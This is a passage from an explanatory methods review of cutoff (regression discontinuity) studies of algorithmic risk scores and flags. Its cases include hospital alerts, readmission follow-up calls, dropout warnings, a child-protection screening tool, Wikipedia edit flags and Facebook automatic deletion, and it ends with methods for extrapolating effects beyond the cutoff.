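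Stanford had also calculated scores silently before the alert went live and in units that didn't have it yet. In those data, escalations were 2.7 points more common just above 65, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1. The lack of significance in this placebo test means little, because the real alert had no significant effect at the same bandwidth of 10.9 either. But the interval nearly rules out a fall of more than four points before anyone saw the scores, so a permanent quirk in the data at 65 is unlikely to explain the main result. Subtracting the earlier jump from the later one, as Albright did in Kentucky, would make the fall 13.1 points, with an interval of roughly 1.5 to 24.7.

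The silent scores didn't prompt any treatment, so they can't rule out the feedback bias that Hait described for maximum scores. Gallo and colleagues acknowledged the problem, but they saw no bunching of scores at 65 and little delay between a patient's first score of 65 or more and the maximum. They also argued that if the alert lowered later scores, the bias would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

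That argument applies only to treatment that lowers scores. If alerts pushed the sickest patients' scores well above 65, the alert would look better than it was. The short delays aren't much reassurance, since a patient whose score kept rising for days would probably have ended up outside the 7-point range. Analyzing patients by their first score would be more convincing.

Another objection is that staff decide on most escalations, so a fall in escalations may not mean that fewer patients deteriorated. For example, the discussion might lead a very ill patient to choose comfort care and stay on the ward. The combined outcome in the last row of the table partly addresses this, because it includes patients who die on the ward without an escalation. The estimated fall in that outcome is smaller and not significant, though the difference between the two estimates may be due to chance.

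The score may also give staff too little time to act. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. The Epic index performed worse than NEWS, a simple score that nurses can add up by hand. At the cutoff for high risk, the Epic index gave a median of one hour's warning, compared with eight hours for NEWS. The short warning makes a ten-point effect more surprising, although an alert from a mediocre score may still help if it makes a nurse and a physician talk about a patient they were both worried about.

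Despite these problems, the cutoff comparison is better than comparing patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they didn't. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* makes the second kind of comparison. It covers 2,906 hospital admissions that triggered an alert, and compares patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But staff chose whom to reassess, and a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond to the alert would presumably count in the second group. Including such patients there would make responding to alerts look effective even if it did nothing.

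Introducing a model in stages lets researchers study its effect without relying on the maximum score or restricting the comparison to patients near the cutoff of 65. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) described plans for such a study at Stanford, in which units adopt the model at different times and researchers compare those that have it with those still waiting. More recently, *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) addressed cutoff designs for models that hospitals update while using them.

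### Follow-up calls at Kaiser Permanente

A much larger hospital study avoids the problem of repeated scores because only the patient's risk on the day of discharge counts. Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, introduced its Transitions Program at 21 hospitals in northern California between January 2016 and May 2017. An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days. If the risk was 25% or more, case managers phoned the patient after discharge to coordinate care. Patients at 45% or more were supposed to get more intensive phone support. Kaiser chose both cutoffs to suit its staffing.

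Marafino, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, found that unplanned readmissions were 2.7 percentage points lower just above the 25% cutoff (interval 2.2 to 3.2). They also used more than 1.5 million discharges to compare changes over time among patients above and below the cutoff. By this estimate, the readmission rate for all patients at or above the cutoff fell by 2.5 points from about 27%, so Kaiser had to assign about 40 patients to the programme to prevent one readmission.

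The agreement between the two methods matters because the cutoff estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. For deaths, Marafino and colleagues fitted lines only to patients near the cutoff, but for readmissions they appear to have fitted straight lines across the whole range of risk. This gives a precise estimate but assumes that the relationship between risk and readmission is straight. The algorithm overestimated risk for patients above 40%, which suggests that the relationship bends. The comparison over time doesn't depend on the shape of those lines, although it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

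Most patients above the cutoff never joined the programme. Case managers tried up to three times to reach each person, and in the period with tracking data they enrolled 35.7% of those assigned. Below the cutoff, hospital staff could add patients they were worried about, such as those who were homeless, but fewer than 1% of low-risk patients enrolled this way. If enrolment rose by about 35 percentage points at the cutoff, dividing the 2.7-point fall by 0.35 would give a reduction of 7.7 points per enrolled patient.

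Marafino and colleagues report a fuzzy estimate of only 3.8 points, with an interval of 2.5 to 5.1. That implies a first stage of about 70 points (2.7 divided by 3.8), twice the gap in enrolment. Their estimates for deaths are also inconsistent. The fall was 0.7 points before dividing and 0.6 in the fuzzy estimate, although dividing by a number below one should make it larger. The most likely explanation is that the fuzzy estimates use different patients or bandwidths, since the tracking data began only in July 2017. The 2.7-point estimate is therefore a better guide to the programme's effect than either figure per enrolled patient.

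The evidence on deaths is weak. The 0.7-point fall is only just statistically significant, the interval for the fuzzy estimate includes zero, and mortality did not change in the comparison over time.

At the 45% cutoff, readmissions fell by 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 2.6 to a rise of 0.1. Marafino and colleagues count this among the signs that the programme helped the riskiest patients less. But patients on both sides of the cutoff were already eligible for the programme, so the estimate measures only the effect of extra phone support for high-risk patients. They received hardly any extra support: enrolled high-risk patients had 5.82 contacts on average, and medium-risk patients had 5.64. Because the cutoff barely changed what staff did, the estimate can't show whether the programme works for people at that level of risk.

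Their comparison over time, which is better evidence on this point, showed no significant reduction in readmissions among high-risk patients. The odds ratio was 0.97 (0.89 to 1.06) for these patients, compared with 0.91 for everyone assigned to the programme. Marafino and Schuler later used the programme's data to predict which patients it would help most. They estimated that choosing patients by predicted benefit could prevent as many as 4,458 readmissions a year, compared with 1,246 under the existing rule. These are predictions from a model, and patients chosen this way might respond less than expected.

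### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Unlike Kaiser's case managers, who had a script and a phone number, Wisconsin's schools each decided what to do when a student crossed a cutoff and the student's risk label changed. The state ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to Liu and colleagues. The system estimated each middle school student's probability of graduating from high school on time, so a low score meant high risk. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list of students twice a year, with green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high.

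According to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), the software put a margin of error, about 0.03 for nearly everyone, on either side of each student's predicted probability and compared the resulting range with 0.785. It labeled students high-risk if the whole range was below 0.785, low-risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate-risk if the range included it. This produced two cutoffs, at predicted probabilities of roughly 0.755 and 0.815. The state had picked 0.785 to get a sensible number of students in each category, and about 11% were labeled high-risk.

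The scores predicted on-time graduation well. Among eighth graders, nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing students on either side of each cutoff, using only districts that had looked at the scores at least once a year.

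| Change of label | Students within 0.01 of the cutoff | Change in on-time graduation, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |

An improvement of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation, according to Perdomo and colleagues. But the data are also consistent with no effect or a small harmful one. The researchers call the result robust to the bandwidth in the sense that it stayed positive and statistically insignificant, though doubling the bandwidth halved the estimate to 2.4 points. For girls, the estimated effect of the high-risk label was almost exactly zero, but the interval extended ten points either way, so there is almost no evidence on whether girls and boys responded differently.

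The study could reliably detect only effects of about ten points or more, so failing to find one isn't much evidence against the labels. If the red label led to tutoring for ten more students in every 100, and tutoring raised their chance of graduating by ten points, the label would produce one extra graduate per 100 students. Detecting that effect with 80% probability would take more than 90 times as many students near the cutoff, even though the tutoring would be well worth having.

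The full 4.8 points would require a much stronger response from schools. About 83% of moderate-risk students graduate anyway, so even help that guaranteed graduation could raise their rate by only 17 points. If the students who got help were typical of that group, schools would have had to give such help to at least 28 more students in every 100 because of the red label. Real help is far less effective, so either schools responded to the label on a large scale or the estimate is partly due to chance.

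A null result could mean that counsellors ignored the labels, that they noticed them but had no tutors to offer, or that students got tutoring and it didn't work. No one can check which, because there is no first-stage estimate of whether the labels changed the help students received. Liu and colleagues report that the state didn't systematically record that help. It recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but didn't require it or give prescriptive guidelines. About two thirds of districts logged in each year, but a single login could download every student's score, and nobody knows what happened to the lists afterwards.

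The comparison could also miss help that worked. A counsellor who ranks students by score and works down the list will treat two neighbouring students alike, even if one is labelled yellow and the other red, so any effect of the system would not appear as a jump at the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues tested for such effects by checking whether the system's predictions improved forecasts of graduation based on other student data. The predictions added almost nothing, but the test relied on small differences between each year's models, so it may have missed an effect.

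A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing schools that have a warning system with schools that don't. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, warning systems had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools also struggled to put the systems into practice. The trial results and the Wisconsin estimates together make a large effect on graduation less likely, though a year is too short to observe graduation.

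In a June 2025 conference paper, Perdomo and colleagues argue more broadly that Wisconsin may not need individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on school and district data. Of the 11% of students ranked riskiest by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% ranked riskiest by the simpler model. Both groups need help, so an intervention that raises graduation by five points would do about as much good in either.

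The argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups, but it might work better for students who are closer to graduating or for those who are furthest behind. The simpler model would also miss struggling students at good schools. But it could guide schoolwide help, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

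### The child protection hotline in Allegheny County

Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, attached a much firmer instruction to a high score. When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One model predicts the risk that officials will remove the child from home, and another predicts the risk of another report. The screen shows the highest score from either model for any child in the family. If the removal score is 18 or more for any child, the worker must open an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to waive the requirement.

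For some time after the launch, a software fault gave the models wrong data, often a zero where a family had a record, so some workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with what workers had seen and done. This is not a cutoff study, but it provides rare evidence on overrides.

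Supervisors and workers often used the waiver. They opened investigations for only 66% of the calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and for 57% of those marked only because of the fault. Workers also caught scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers could do this probably because they heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. They conclude that full automation would be risky and that people need the freedom to contradict an algorithm.

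The evidence supports that conclusion for faulty inputs, but it doesn't show that workers' overrides improve on a tool that is working properly, because the study's main measure is how well workers' decisions match the corrected score. A worker who investigates a family with a displayed score of 12 and a correct score of 19 has made the decision that the repaired software would have recommended. The study does have some independent evidence. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families that workers screened out.

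The fault also leaves the effect of the mandatory rule unclear. Among calls that should have been mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the screen displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that neither the displayed score nor the supervisor's approval made a difference. Yet the share of such calls that workers investigated rose from 58% before the tool's launch to 71% after it, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

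One way to reconcile these findings is that the fault didn't affect scores at random. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts the score most when a family has a long record, and a worker who can see that record might investigate regardless of the score. Workers might also have learned from the tool which parts of a family's history matter, and so needed the score less. Comparing correct and faulty scores can't separate these explanations from an effect of the rule.

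A comparison at the cutoff of 18 could measure the effect of requiring an investigation, with waivers, instead of leaving the decision to the call worker, at least for families near the cutoff. The way the tool combines its two models would also help separate the effect of the rule from that of the displayed score. For example, two families might both score 19 for the risk of another report but have highest removal scores of 17 and 18. Both workers would see 19, but only the second would need a supervisor's approval to close the case. If the second family were more likely to face an investigation, the displayed score couldn't be the reason.

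The analyst would need the removal scores as calculated at the time of each call, with any errors left uncorrected, and preferably the predicted probabilities behind them, since each whole-number score covers 5% of the distribution. The jump at 18 could also overstate how many investigations the rule adds, because investigators can handle a limited number of cases and workers may screen out more families below the cutoff to make room for those above it.

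## What have cutoff studies found in content moderation?

The Stanford and Wisconsin studies had too few cases near their cutoffs to detect moderate effects. Websites that moderate what users write seldom have this problem, because software scores every edit or comment as it arrives. The main cutoff studies of moderation use millions of cases from Wikipedia and Facebook. On Wikipedia, the software puts a coloured flag beside high-scoring edits, and volunteers decide what to do about them. On Facebook, the software immediately hides or deletes high-scoring comments.

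### Flags on Wikipedia edits

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other editors can revert an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. A machine-learning model called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for the probability that it is damaging. A tool called RCFilters compares the score with three cutoffs and marks edits as "maybe damaging" (yellow), "likely damaging" (orange) or "very likely damaging" (red).

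TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied these flags in 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. They drew a weighted sample from edits scored within 0.03 of a cutoff. There were about 14.2 million such edits at the lowest cutoff, 2.3 million at the middle one and 395,000 at the highest. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

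| Flag above the cutoff | All editors | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 6% to 17% | 13.5% to 19.2% | 4.6% to 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | 25% to 47% | 33.5% to 50.2% | 15.5% to 44.5% |
| Very likely damaging | 73% to 80% | odds up by 43–62% | odds up by 11–49% |

Each pair of percentages gives the model's predicted share of English Wikipedia edits reverted just below and just above the cutoff. An orange flag nearly doubled an edit's chance of being reverted, although edits on either side of the cutoff were almost equally likely to be damaging.

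The RCFilters study measures how a flag affects human reviewers more directly than most studies do. Kentucky's recommendation and Stanford's alert each came with extra duties, but RCFilters only adds a colour. Volunteers can revert edits on both sides of the cutoff, and the page history records every revert.

The jump could still reflect more people looking at flagged edits, the same people judging them more harshly, or both. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, TeBlunthuis notes that a flagged edit is both more visible to moderators and more suspicious-looking. The edit history can't be used to separate the two responses because it doesn't show which edits a moderator examined and left alone.

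The middle cutoff gives the most trustworthy estimate. At the highest cutoff, some language editions use bots to revert edits, so the bots may account for part of the jump. At the lowest, the yellow flag is off by default, so such a large effect is surprising. The estimates at that cutoff are also inconsistent. The jump is at least 11 points for all editors, but 5.7 points for unregistered editors and 9.7 for registered ones. If the mix of editors is the same on both sides of the cutoff, the overall jump has to lie between those two figures. Either the mix changes at the cutoff or the fitted curves don't match the data.

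### Did the flags make moderation fairer?

Wikipedia shows an unregistered editor's IP address instead of a username, and moderators tend to watch edits by unregistered editors closely. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether flags would make moderators rely less on whether an editor was registered. At the middle cutoff, the revert rate for unflagged edits was 18 percentage points higher for unregistered editors than for registered ones. For flagged edits, the gap was 5.7 points.

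The gap narrowed because moderators reverted both groups more often when edits were flagged, with a larger increase for registered editors. This may still be fairer, because ORES overestimates the risk of edits by unregistered editors. At any given score, their edits are on average less damaging than those by registered editors, so impartial moderators would revert them less often. Without the flag, moderators reverted them much more often.

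The result was the opposite for a second signal, whether an editor has a user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile). Newcomers often don't have one, and the list of recent changes shows this by printing their names in red. At the lowest cutoff, the flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered editors without a user page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one, so the gap grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

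TeBlunthuis and colleagues also looked at whether the reverts were justified. They called a revert controversial if someone other than the edit's author or the reverter later undid it. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that were controversial fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the middle cutoff and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the highest. There was no clear change at the lowest cutoff, or at any cutoff for editors without a user page.

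They take the falls as evidence that flagging lowered the false positive rate, which they define as the chance that a good edit gets reverted. But their analysis covers only edits that moderators reverted, and the flag changed which edits those were. As with the benefits agency's refused claims, the share of mistakes can fall while the number of mistakes rises. The number of undone reverts among all edits is the share reverted times the share of those reverts that a third editor undid:

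$$P(\text{undone revert})=P(\text{revert})\times P(\text{undone}\mid\text{revert})$$

For unregistered editors at the middle cutoff, this gives:

| Per 1,000 edits | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted | 335 | 502 |
| Reverted, and a third editor undid the revert | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Reverted, and the revert stood | 325 | 488 |

Undone reverts rose by more than a third. Even if the flag's effect on reverts were at the low end of the paper's interval and its effect on controversy at the favourable end, there would be about 13 per 1,000 edits above the cutoff. The number of good edits should be about the same on both sides, so if undone reverts are a fair measure of mistakes, the false positive rate went up. At the highest cutoff, the same calculation gives about 24 undone reverts per 1,000 edits below and 23 above, which is practically no change. (It uses the revert rate for all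 editors, since unregistered editors made 94% of the edits there.)

The orange flag isn't necessarily harmful. It led to 167 more reverts per 1,000 edits, and third editors undid only about four more. If those four were the only mistaken reverts, moderators would have removed more than 160 additional damaging edits and about four good ones, which most communities would accept.

However, a revert that nobody undoes may still be wrong. A third editor has to notice the revert to undo it, and may see the same orange flag and assume the revert was right. Flagging could therefore reduce the share of wrong reverts that editors correct, as well as the share of reverts that are wrong.

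TeBlunthuis has released the data and code, so anyone could now improve on this rough calculation. To test whether undone reverts rose at the cutoff, an analyst would keep every edit near it, reverted or not, and estimate the jump in the share that were reverted and then restored, with a confidence interval.

To test whether moderation became fairer, an analyst would need volunteers to judge a random sample of edits from both sides of the cutoff, without knowing the score, the flag, the editor or what happened to the edit. The analyst could then compare how often moderators reverted good edits with and without a flag, separately for registered and unregistered editors, and how many damaging edits they missed. Wikipedia already has most of what this requires, because the volunteers who label training data for ORES use an interface that hides who made each edit. If the flag raised the share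 of good edits reverted from 5% to 8%, detecting the change would take roughly 4,200 good edits on each side, using the earlier formula with a design effect of 4.

### A second study of the same flags

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used*, examined the same three flags in 17 of the language editions, using about four million edits from 2019 and 2020 and the same 0.03 window. They found far smaller effects than TeBlunthuis and colleagues, who had found that the orange flag raised reverts by 22 percentage points. Wang and Zhu's estimates imply increases of less than one point for the yellow and orange flags and about three points for the red flag.

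TeBlunthuis's blog post describes this as a replication of much of the original work. The effects are in the same direction, but their sizes differ by more than sampling error can explain. One possible reason is that Wikipedia changed the cutoffs over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server logs to find the cutoff in force at the time of each edit, while Wang and Zhu's formula has a single cutoff for each flag in each language edition. If Wang and Zhu applied that cutoff to edits made when a different one was in force, they would have put many flagged edits on the unflagged side and vice versa, which would shrink the estimated jump. They may have accounted for the changes in a way the formula doesn't show.

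The two studies also cover different periods. TeBlunthuis and colleagues sampled edits from just after each edition introduced the system, when moderators may have paid more attention to it. The papers also give conflicting accounts of whether moderators had to switch the filters on. Until someone reanalyses both datasets together, it is safer to conclude that flags increase reverts than to rely on either estimate of the size of the increase.

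Wang and Zhu's results also weaken the claim about fairness. Flags affected registered editors more than unregistered ones only at the lowest cutoff. Even there, the flag narrowed the gap between the two groups in small communities, widened it in medium-sized ones and made no detectable difference in large ones.

They also found that small communities responded mainly to the yellow flag and large ones to the red. They suggest that moderators in large communities have to concentrate on the worst vandalism, while those in small communities have time for doubtful edits. If so, the effect of a flag depends on the moderators' workload, and an average across language editions may not describe any of them well.

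### Automatic deletion on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million comments that adult US users wrote in English on public Facebook posts between June and August 2022. Facebook's software scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one cutoff, the software hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher cutoff, it deletes the comment and warns the commenter. Commenters who have recently broken the rules also can't post for a day.

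People affect the treatment mainly through user reports, which are one reason the design is fuzzy. No moderator reads the comment before the software acts, so the study measures the effect of an automatic action and can't show whether a human reviewer would improve on the software. If Facebook instead sent comments above the cutoff to moderators who could restore them, the same method would measure the effect of human review.

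For each user and each thread, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff and tracked what happened afterwards. They measured rule-breaking by counting the later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Because the software already hides comments just below the second cutoff, the estimates at that cutoff compare deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone.

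| Later activity | Average just below the deletion cutoff | Effect of deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking comments in threads of up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| All comments in those threads | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Rule-breaking comments by first-time offenders within 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| All posts and comments by first-time offenders within 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |

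Deletion roughly halved first-time offenders' rule-breaking in the following week. Part of the drop came from their writing less, but they also seem to have become somewhat more careful, since the share of what they wrote that broke the rules fell from about 1.8% to about 1.3%. In the shorter threads, most of the reduction in rule-breaking came from people other than the author of the deleted comment. These people saw no sign that a comment had been deleted, which suggests that a threat left in view provokes more rule-breaking.

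Over 28 days, deletion still reduced first-time offenders' rule-breaking comments by 0.19, but its effect on how much they wrote was no longer significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people went back to commenting but not to breaking the rules. The return to commenting is uncertain, because the 28-day estimate is two fewer posts and comments, with an interval from ten fewer to six more. Users may never have made up for the comments they didn't write in the first week.

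A more basic problem is that the study relies on Facebook's own systems to identify rule-breaking, so a user who learns to misspell threats to evade the software would appear to have reformed. The study also doesn't show whether the deletions were correct. Deleting a harmless joke might also make its author more cautious, which would count as a success in the analysis.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author or on other participants. For first-time offenders, the estimated change in later rule-breaking was 0.007 comments in a week, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. This interval rules out a reduction even a tenth as large as the one from deletion, whereas Wisconsin's null result was compatible with large effects. One explanation is that only deletion comes with a warning, so an author may never learn that a comment was hidden.

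### Later studies on Nextdoor and X

The Facebook study measured the effect of hiding comments only at one cutoff, and hiding might work better for more offensive comments. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the second, which began in November 2023, software hid from half the users every post and comment that scored 0.70 or more for toxicity. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but they didn't visit or write significantly more, and they didn't write fewer offensive posts or comments.

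The trial makes the Facebook result more convincing because it covers everything above the cutoff, including the most offensive content. But it randomised readers, so half of the users could still see the posts hidden from the other half. It therefore shows the effect of seeing fewer offensive posts. It does not show how authors would respond if nobody saw theirs.

On X, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays those with a helpfulness score of at least 0.4. Two studies use this cutoff, although it does not send cases to a moderator. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that the odds of an author deleting a post were about 103% higher if its note was displayed (99% interval 80% to 130%). *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) examines whether people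 keep writing notes after X publishes one of theirs. If displaying a note brings it more ratings, its score may change afterwards, and analysts would face the same problem as with hospital scores recalculated after an alert.

### What platforms would have to release

Even with Facebook's enormous dataset, some effects can't be estimated precisely. Fewer than 50,000 threads with more than 20 comments had a suitable comment near the deletion cutoff, and the number of replies varies so much that the estimated effect on later comments ranges from 83 fewer to 169 more. If the disagreement about Wikipedia's flags comes from using the wrong cutoffs, more data wouldn't resolve it.

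Outsiders can rarely run such studies on commercial platforms. As Grüning and Katsaros point out, platforms publish figures on removed content only as totals. A monthly count of deleted comments includes neither scores nor the comments that stayed up, so researchers can't use it to compare comments on either side of a cutoff. One of the Facebook study's three authors works at Meta, which owns Facebook. The Wikipedia study used public edit histories, logged scores and a record of when the cutoffs changed, but its authors weren't entirely independent either, since Halfaker helped develop ORES.

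A platform would have to release a record for every item near the cutoff, including those that nobody acted on. Each record would need the score and cutoff at the time, any flag or automatic action, what happened later, and whether a person or software did it. To study human review, analysts would also need to know which items a moderator opened and left alone, so they could distinguish items that a moderator considered and approved from those that nobody read.

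Platforms may worry that publishing scores would help people write threats that fall just below the cutoff. They could instead give approved researchers each item's distance from the cutoff, after a delay of some months. That distance is precise enough for the comparison, and old distances are of little use to someone trying to evade the current model.

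## How far do estimates extend beyond the cutoff?

Even if a platform released every record near its cutoff, researchers could estimate the effect only for items near the cutoff. The same limit applies to the benefits agency. At a score of 70, review lowers the error rate by six percentage points, from 20% to 14%. But the 10,000 claims the agency reviews each year are spread evenly over scores from 70 to 100, so very few of them score 70.

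The estimate at the cutoff is nearly all the agency needs to decide whether to lower the cutoff from 70 to 68, because the change would add about 670 reviews of claims that closely resemble those at 70. To know how many errors review prevents in a year, the agency needs the effect at every score it reviews.

| Effect at 70 | Effect at 100 | Errors prevented among 10,000 reviewed claims | Further errors prevented by a cutoff of 68 |
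|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 12 points | 900 | 39 |
| 6 points | 6 points | 600 | 40 |
| 6 points | 0 points | 300 | 41 |

In all three rows, the effect changes linearly with the score and the jump at 70 is the same. The annual total is three times as large in the first row as in the last, but the benefit of lowering the cutoff slightly is nearly the same.

The effect could rise with the score because there are more errors to find. At scores near 70, 20 of every 100 claims are invalid and reviewers stop eight of them. If 40 of every 100 are invalid at a score of 100, and reviewers still stop the same proportion, they stop 16. But a very high score might make reviewers suspicious of every claimant. If they also refuse 16 valid claims, review does not reduce the total number of errors. In another setting, Kaiser Permanente's follow-up calls seemed to help the riskiest patients less than others.

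An agency has to extrapolate when it knows only average error rates, or when it cares about an outcome such as rent arrears. It doesn't have to if it can directly count the errors that reviewers correct and introduce.

### How fast the effect changes at the cutoff

The regression that estimates the jump also gives some information about nearby scores. Below 70, the slope of the fitted line shows how fast errors rise with the score when nobody reviews the claims. Above 70, it shows how fast they rise with review. Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, show that the difference between the two slopes at the cutoff is the rate at which the effect changes with the score. Write $\pi(x)$ for the effect of review on the error rate at score $x$, and $g'_-$ and $g'_+$ for the slopes just below and just above the cutoff.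 Then

$$\pi'(70)=g'_+-g'_-,\qquad \pi(x)\approx\pi(70)+(x-70)\,\pi'(70)$$

Suppose errors rise by 0.8 percentage points per score point below 70 and by 0.6 above it. The effect at 70 is −6 percentage points, and it changes by −0.2 with each additional score point. It would be −6.4 at 72 and, if the lines stayed straight, −12 at 100.

Dong and Lewbel apply this to a Massachusetts scholarship that waives tuition at the state's public colleges for students whose test scores reach a threshold. Among 18,456 students within ten points of the threshold, qualifying raised the probability of choosing a four-year public college by 8.1 percentage points. The effect shrank by 1.9 percentage points with each additional test point, probably because stronger students could get into better private colleges. By this estimate, the effect would be 12 percentage points if the state lowered the threshold by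 two test points.

The same line gives implausible results further away. The effect would reach zero about four points above the threshold, and ten points above it the scholarship would make students 11 percentage points less likely to choose a public college. It's hard to see why free tuition would deter that many students. The slope is informative only about the next few scores. If the effect changes quickly at the cutoff, the estimate doesn't apply even to cases slightly further away.

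Slopes are also harder to estimate than jumps. With 5,000 claims on each side, spread over ten score points, the 95% interval for the agency's jump would extend about three percentage points either way. The interval for the change in the effect per score point would extend about half a percentage point either way. That adds up to 15 percentage points by a score of 100, so the agency couldn't distinguish between the three rows of the table.

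If staff don't always follow the cutoff rule, the share of compliers (the claims that staff review only because they fall above the cutoff) may change with the score too. The agency then needs to separate changes in the effect of review from changes in how often staff do it. In the earlier example, the first stage was 0.7 and the effect on compliers was six points. If the fall in errors grows by 0.2 points per score point, and the first stage by 0.01, the effect on compliers grows by

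$$\frac{0.2-0.01\times 6}{0.7}=0.2$$

Dividing 0.2 by 0.7 without the correction would give 0.29, which would wrongly count staff's greater willingness to review higher-scoring claims as a greater benefit per review.

### Predicting what would have happened without review

For claims further above 70, the agency can observe average outcomes with review but not without it. Most extrapolation methods try to estimate the average outcomes these claims would have had without review.

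The simplest approach is to extend the line from below 70 and limit how much the true curve could bend away from it. If the slope of the curve can change by at most $B$ per score point, the extended line is wrong by at most $Bd^2/2$ at a distance of $d$ points. Suppose the extended line implies that review prevents six errors per 100 claims at every score, and the analyst assumes $B=0.02$. The estimate could then be off by 0.04 percentage points at a score of 72, one percentage point at 80 and nine at 100. Averaged over all the reviewed claims, it could be off by three percentage points, so review could prevent anywhere from 300 to 900 errors, which is the full range in the table even before allowing for sampling error.

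The agency cannot tell from the data whether the chosen limit is right, because it reviews every claim above 70. It could look at how sharply the curve bends below the cutoff, but the curve might bend more above it. If the agency ran the algorithm for some months before anyone acted on the scores, it has better evidence, because it can see what happened to unreviewed claims that scored 90. It then has to assume that such claims haven't changed much since.

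Angrist and Rokkanen's 2012 working paper, *Wanna Get Away?*, proposed a second approach, which uses facts about the claimants to explain why outcomes change with the score. Suppose that at every score from 50 to 70, 18% of claimants with irregular earnings fall into arrears, compared with 6% of those with regular earnings. Arrears then rise with the score only because irregular earnings become more common. If 80% of claimants at a score of 85 have irregular earnings, about 15.6% of all claimants there would have fallen into arrears without review. If 20% actually do, review raised the arrears rate by 4.4 percentage points.

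This approach assumes that the score has no further connection with the outcome once the analyst accounts for these facts. The analyst can test this separately among unreviewed claims below 70 and reviewed claims above it. The assumption is hard to defend for a risk score. Claims that share all the facts behind the score also share the score, so no unreviewed claim matches a reviewed one at 85. If the analyst accounts for only some of the facts, the others still affect the score, and the algorithm presumably uses them because they predict trouble. The approach is more promising if the outcome is quite different from the one the algorithm was built to predict.

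### Using more than one cutoff

Offices sometimes use different cutoffs, so one office reviews the kind of claim that another leaves alone. Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018) use such variation in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* to estimate how a subsidised loan programme in Colombia affected students whose test scores were not close to their own cutoff.

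Suppose the agency's eastern office reviews claims from 70 upwards and its western office from 80. At every score below 70, where neither office reviews anything, the eastern office has an error rate two percentage points lower. At a score of 75, the error rate is 25% in the west, without review, and 16% in the east, with review. If the two-point gap would have continued, the east would have had an error rate of 23% without review, so review lowered it by seven points:

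$$16-(25-2)=-7$$

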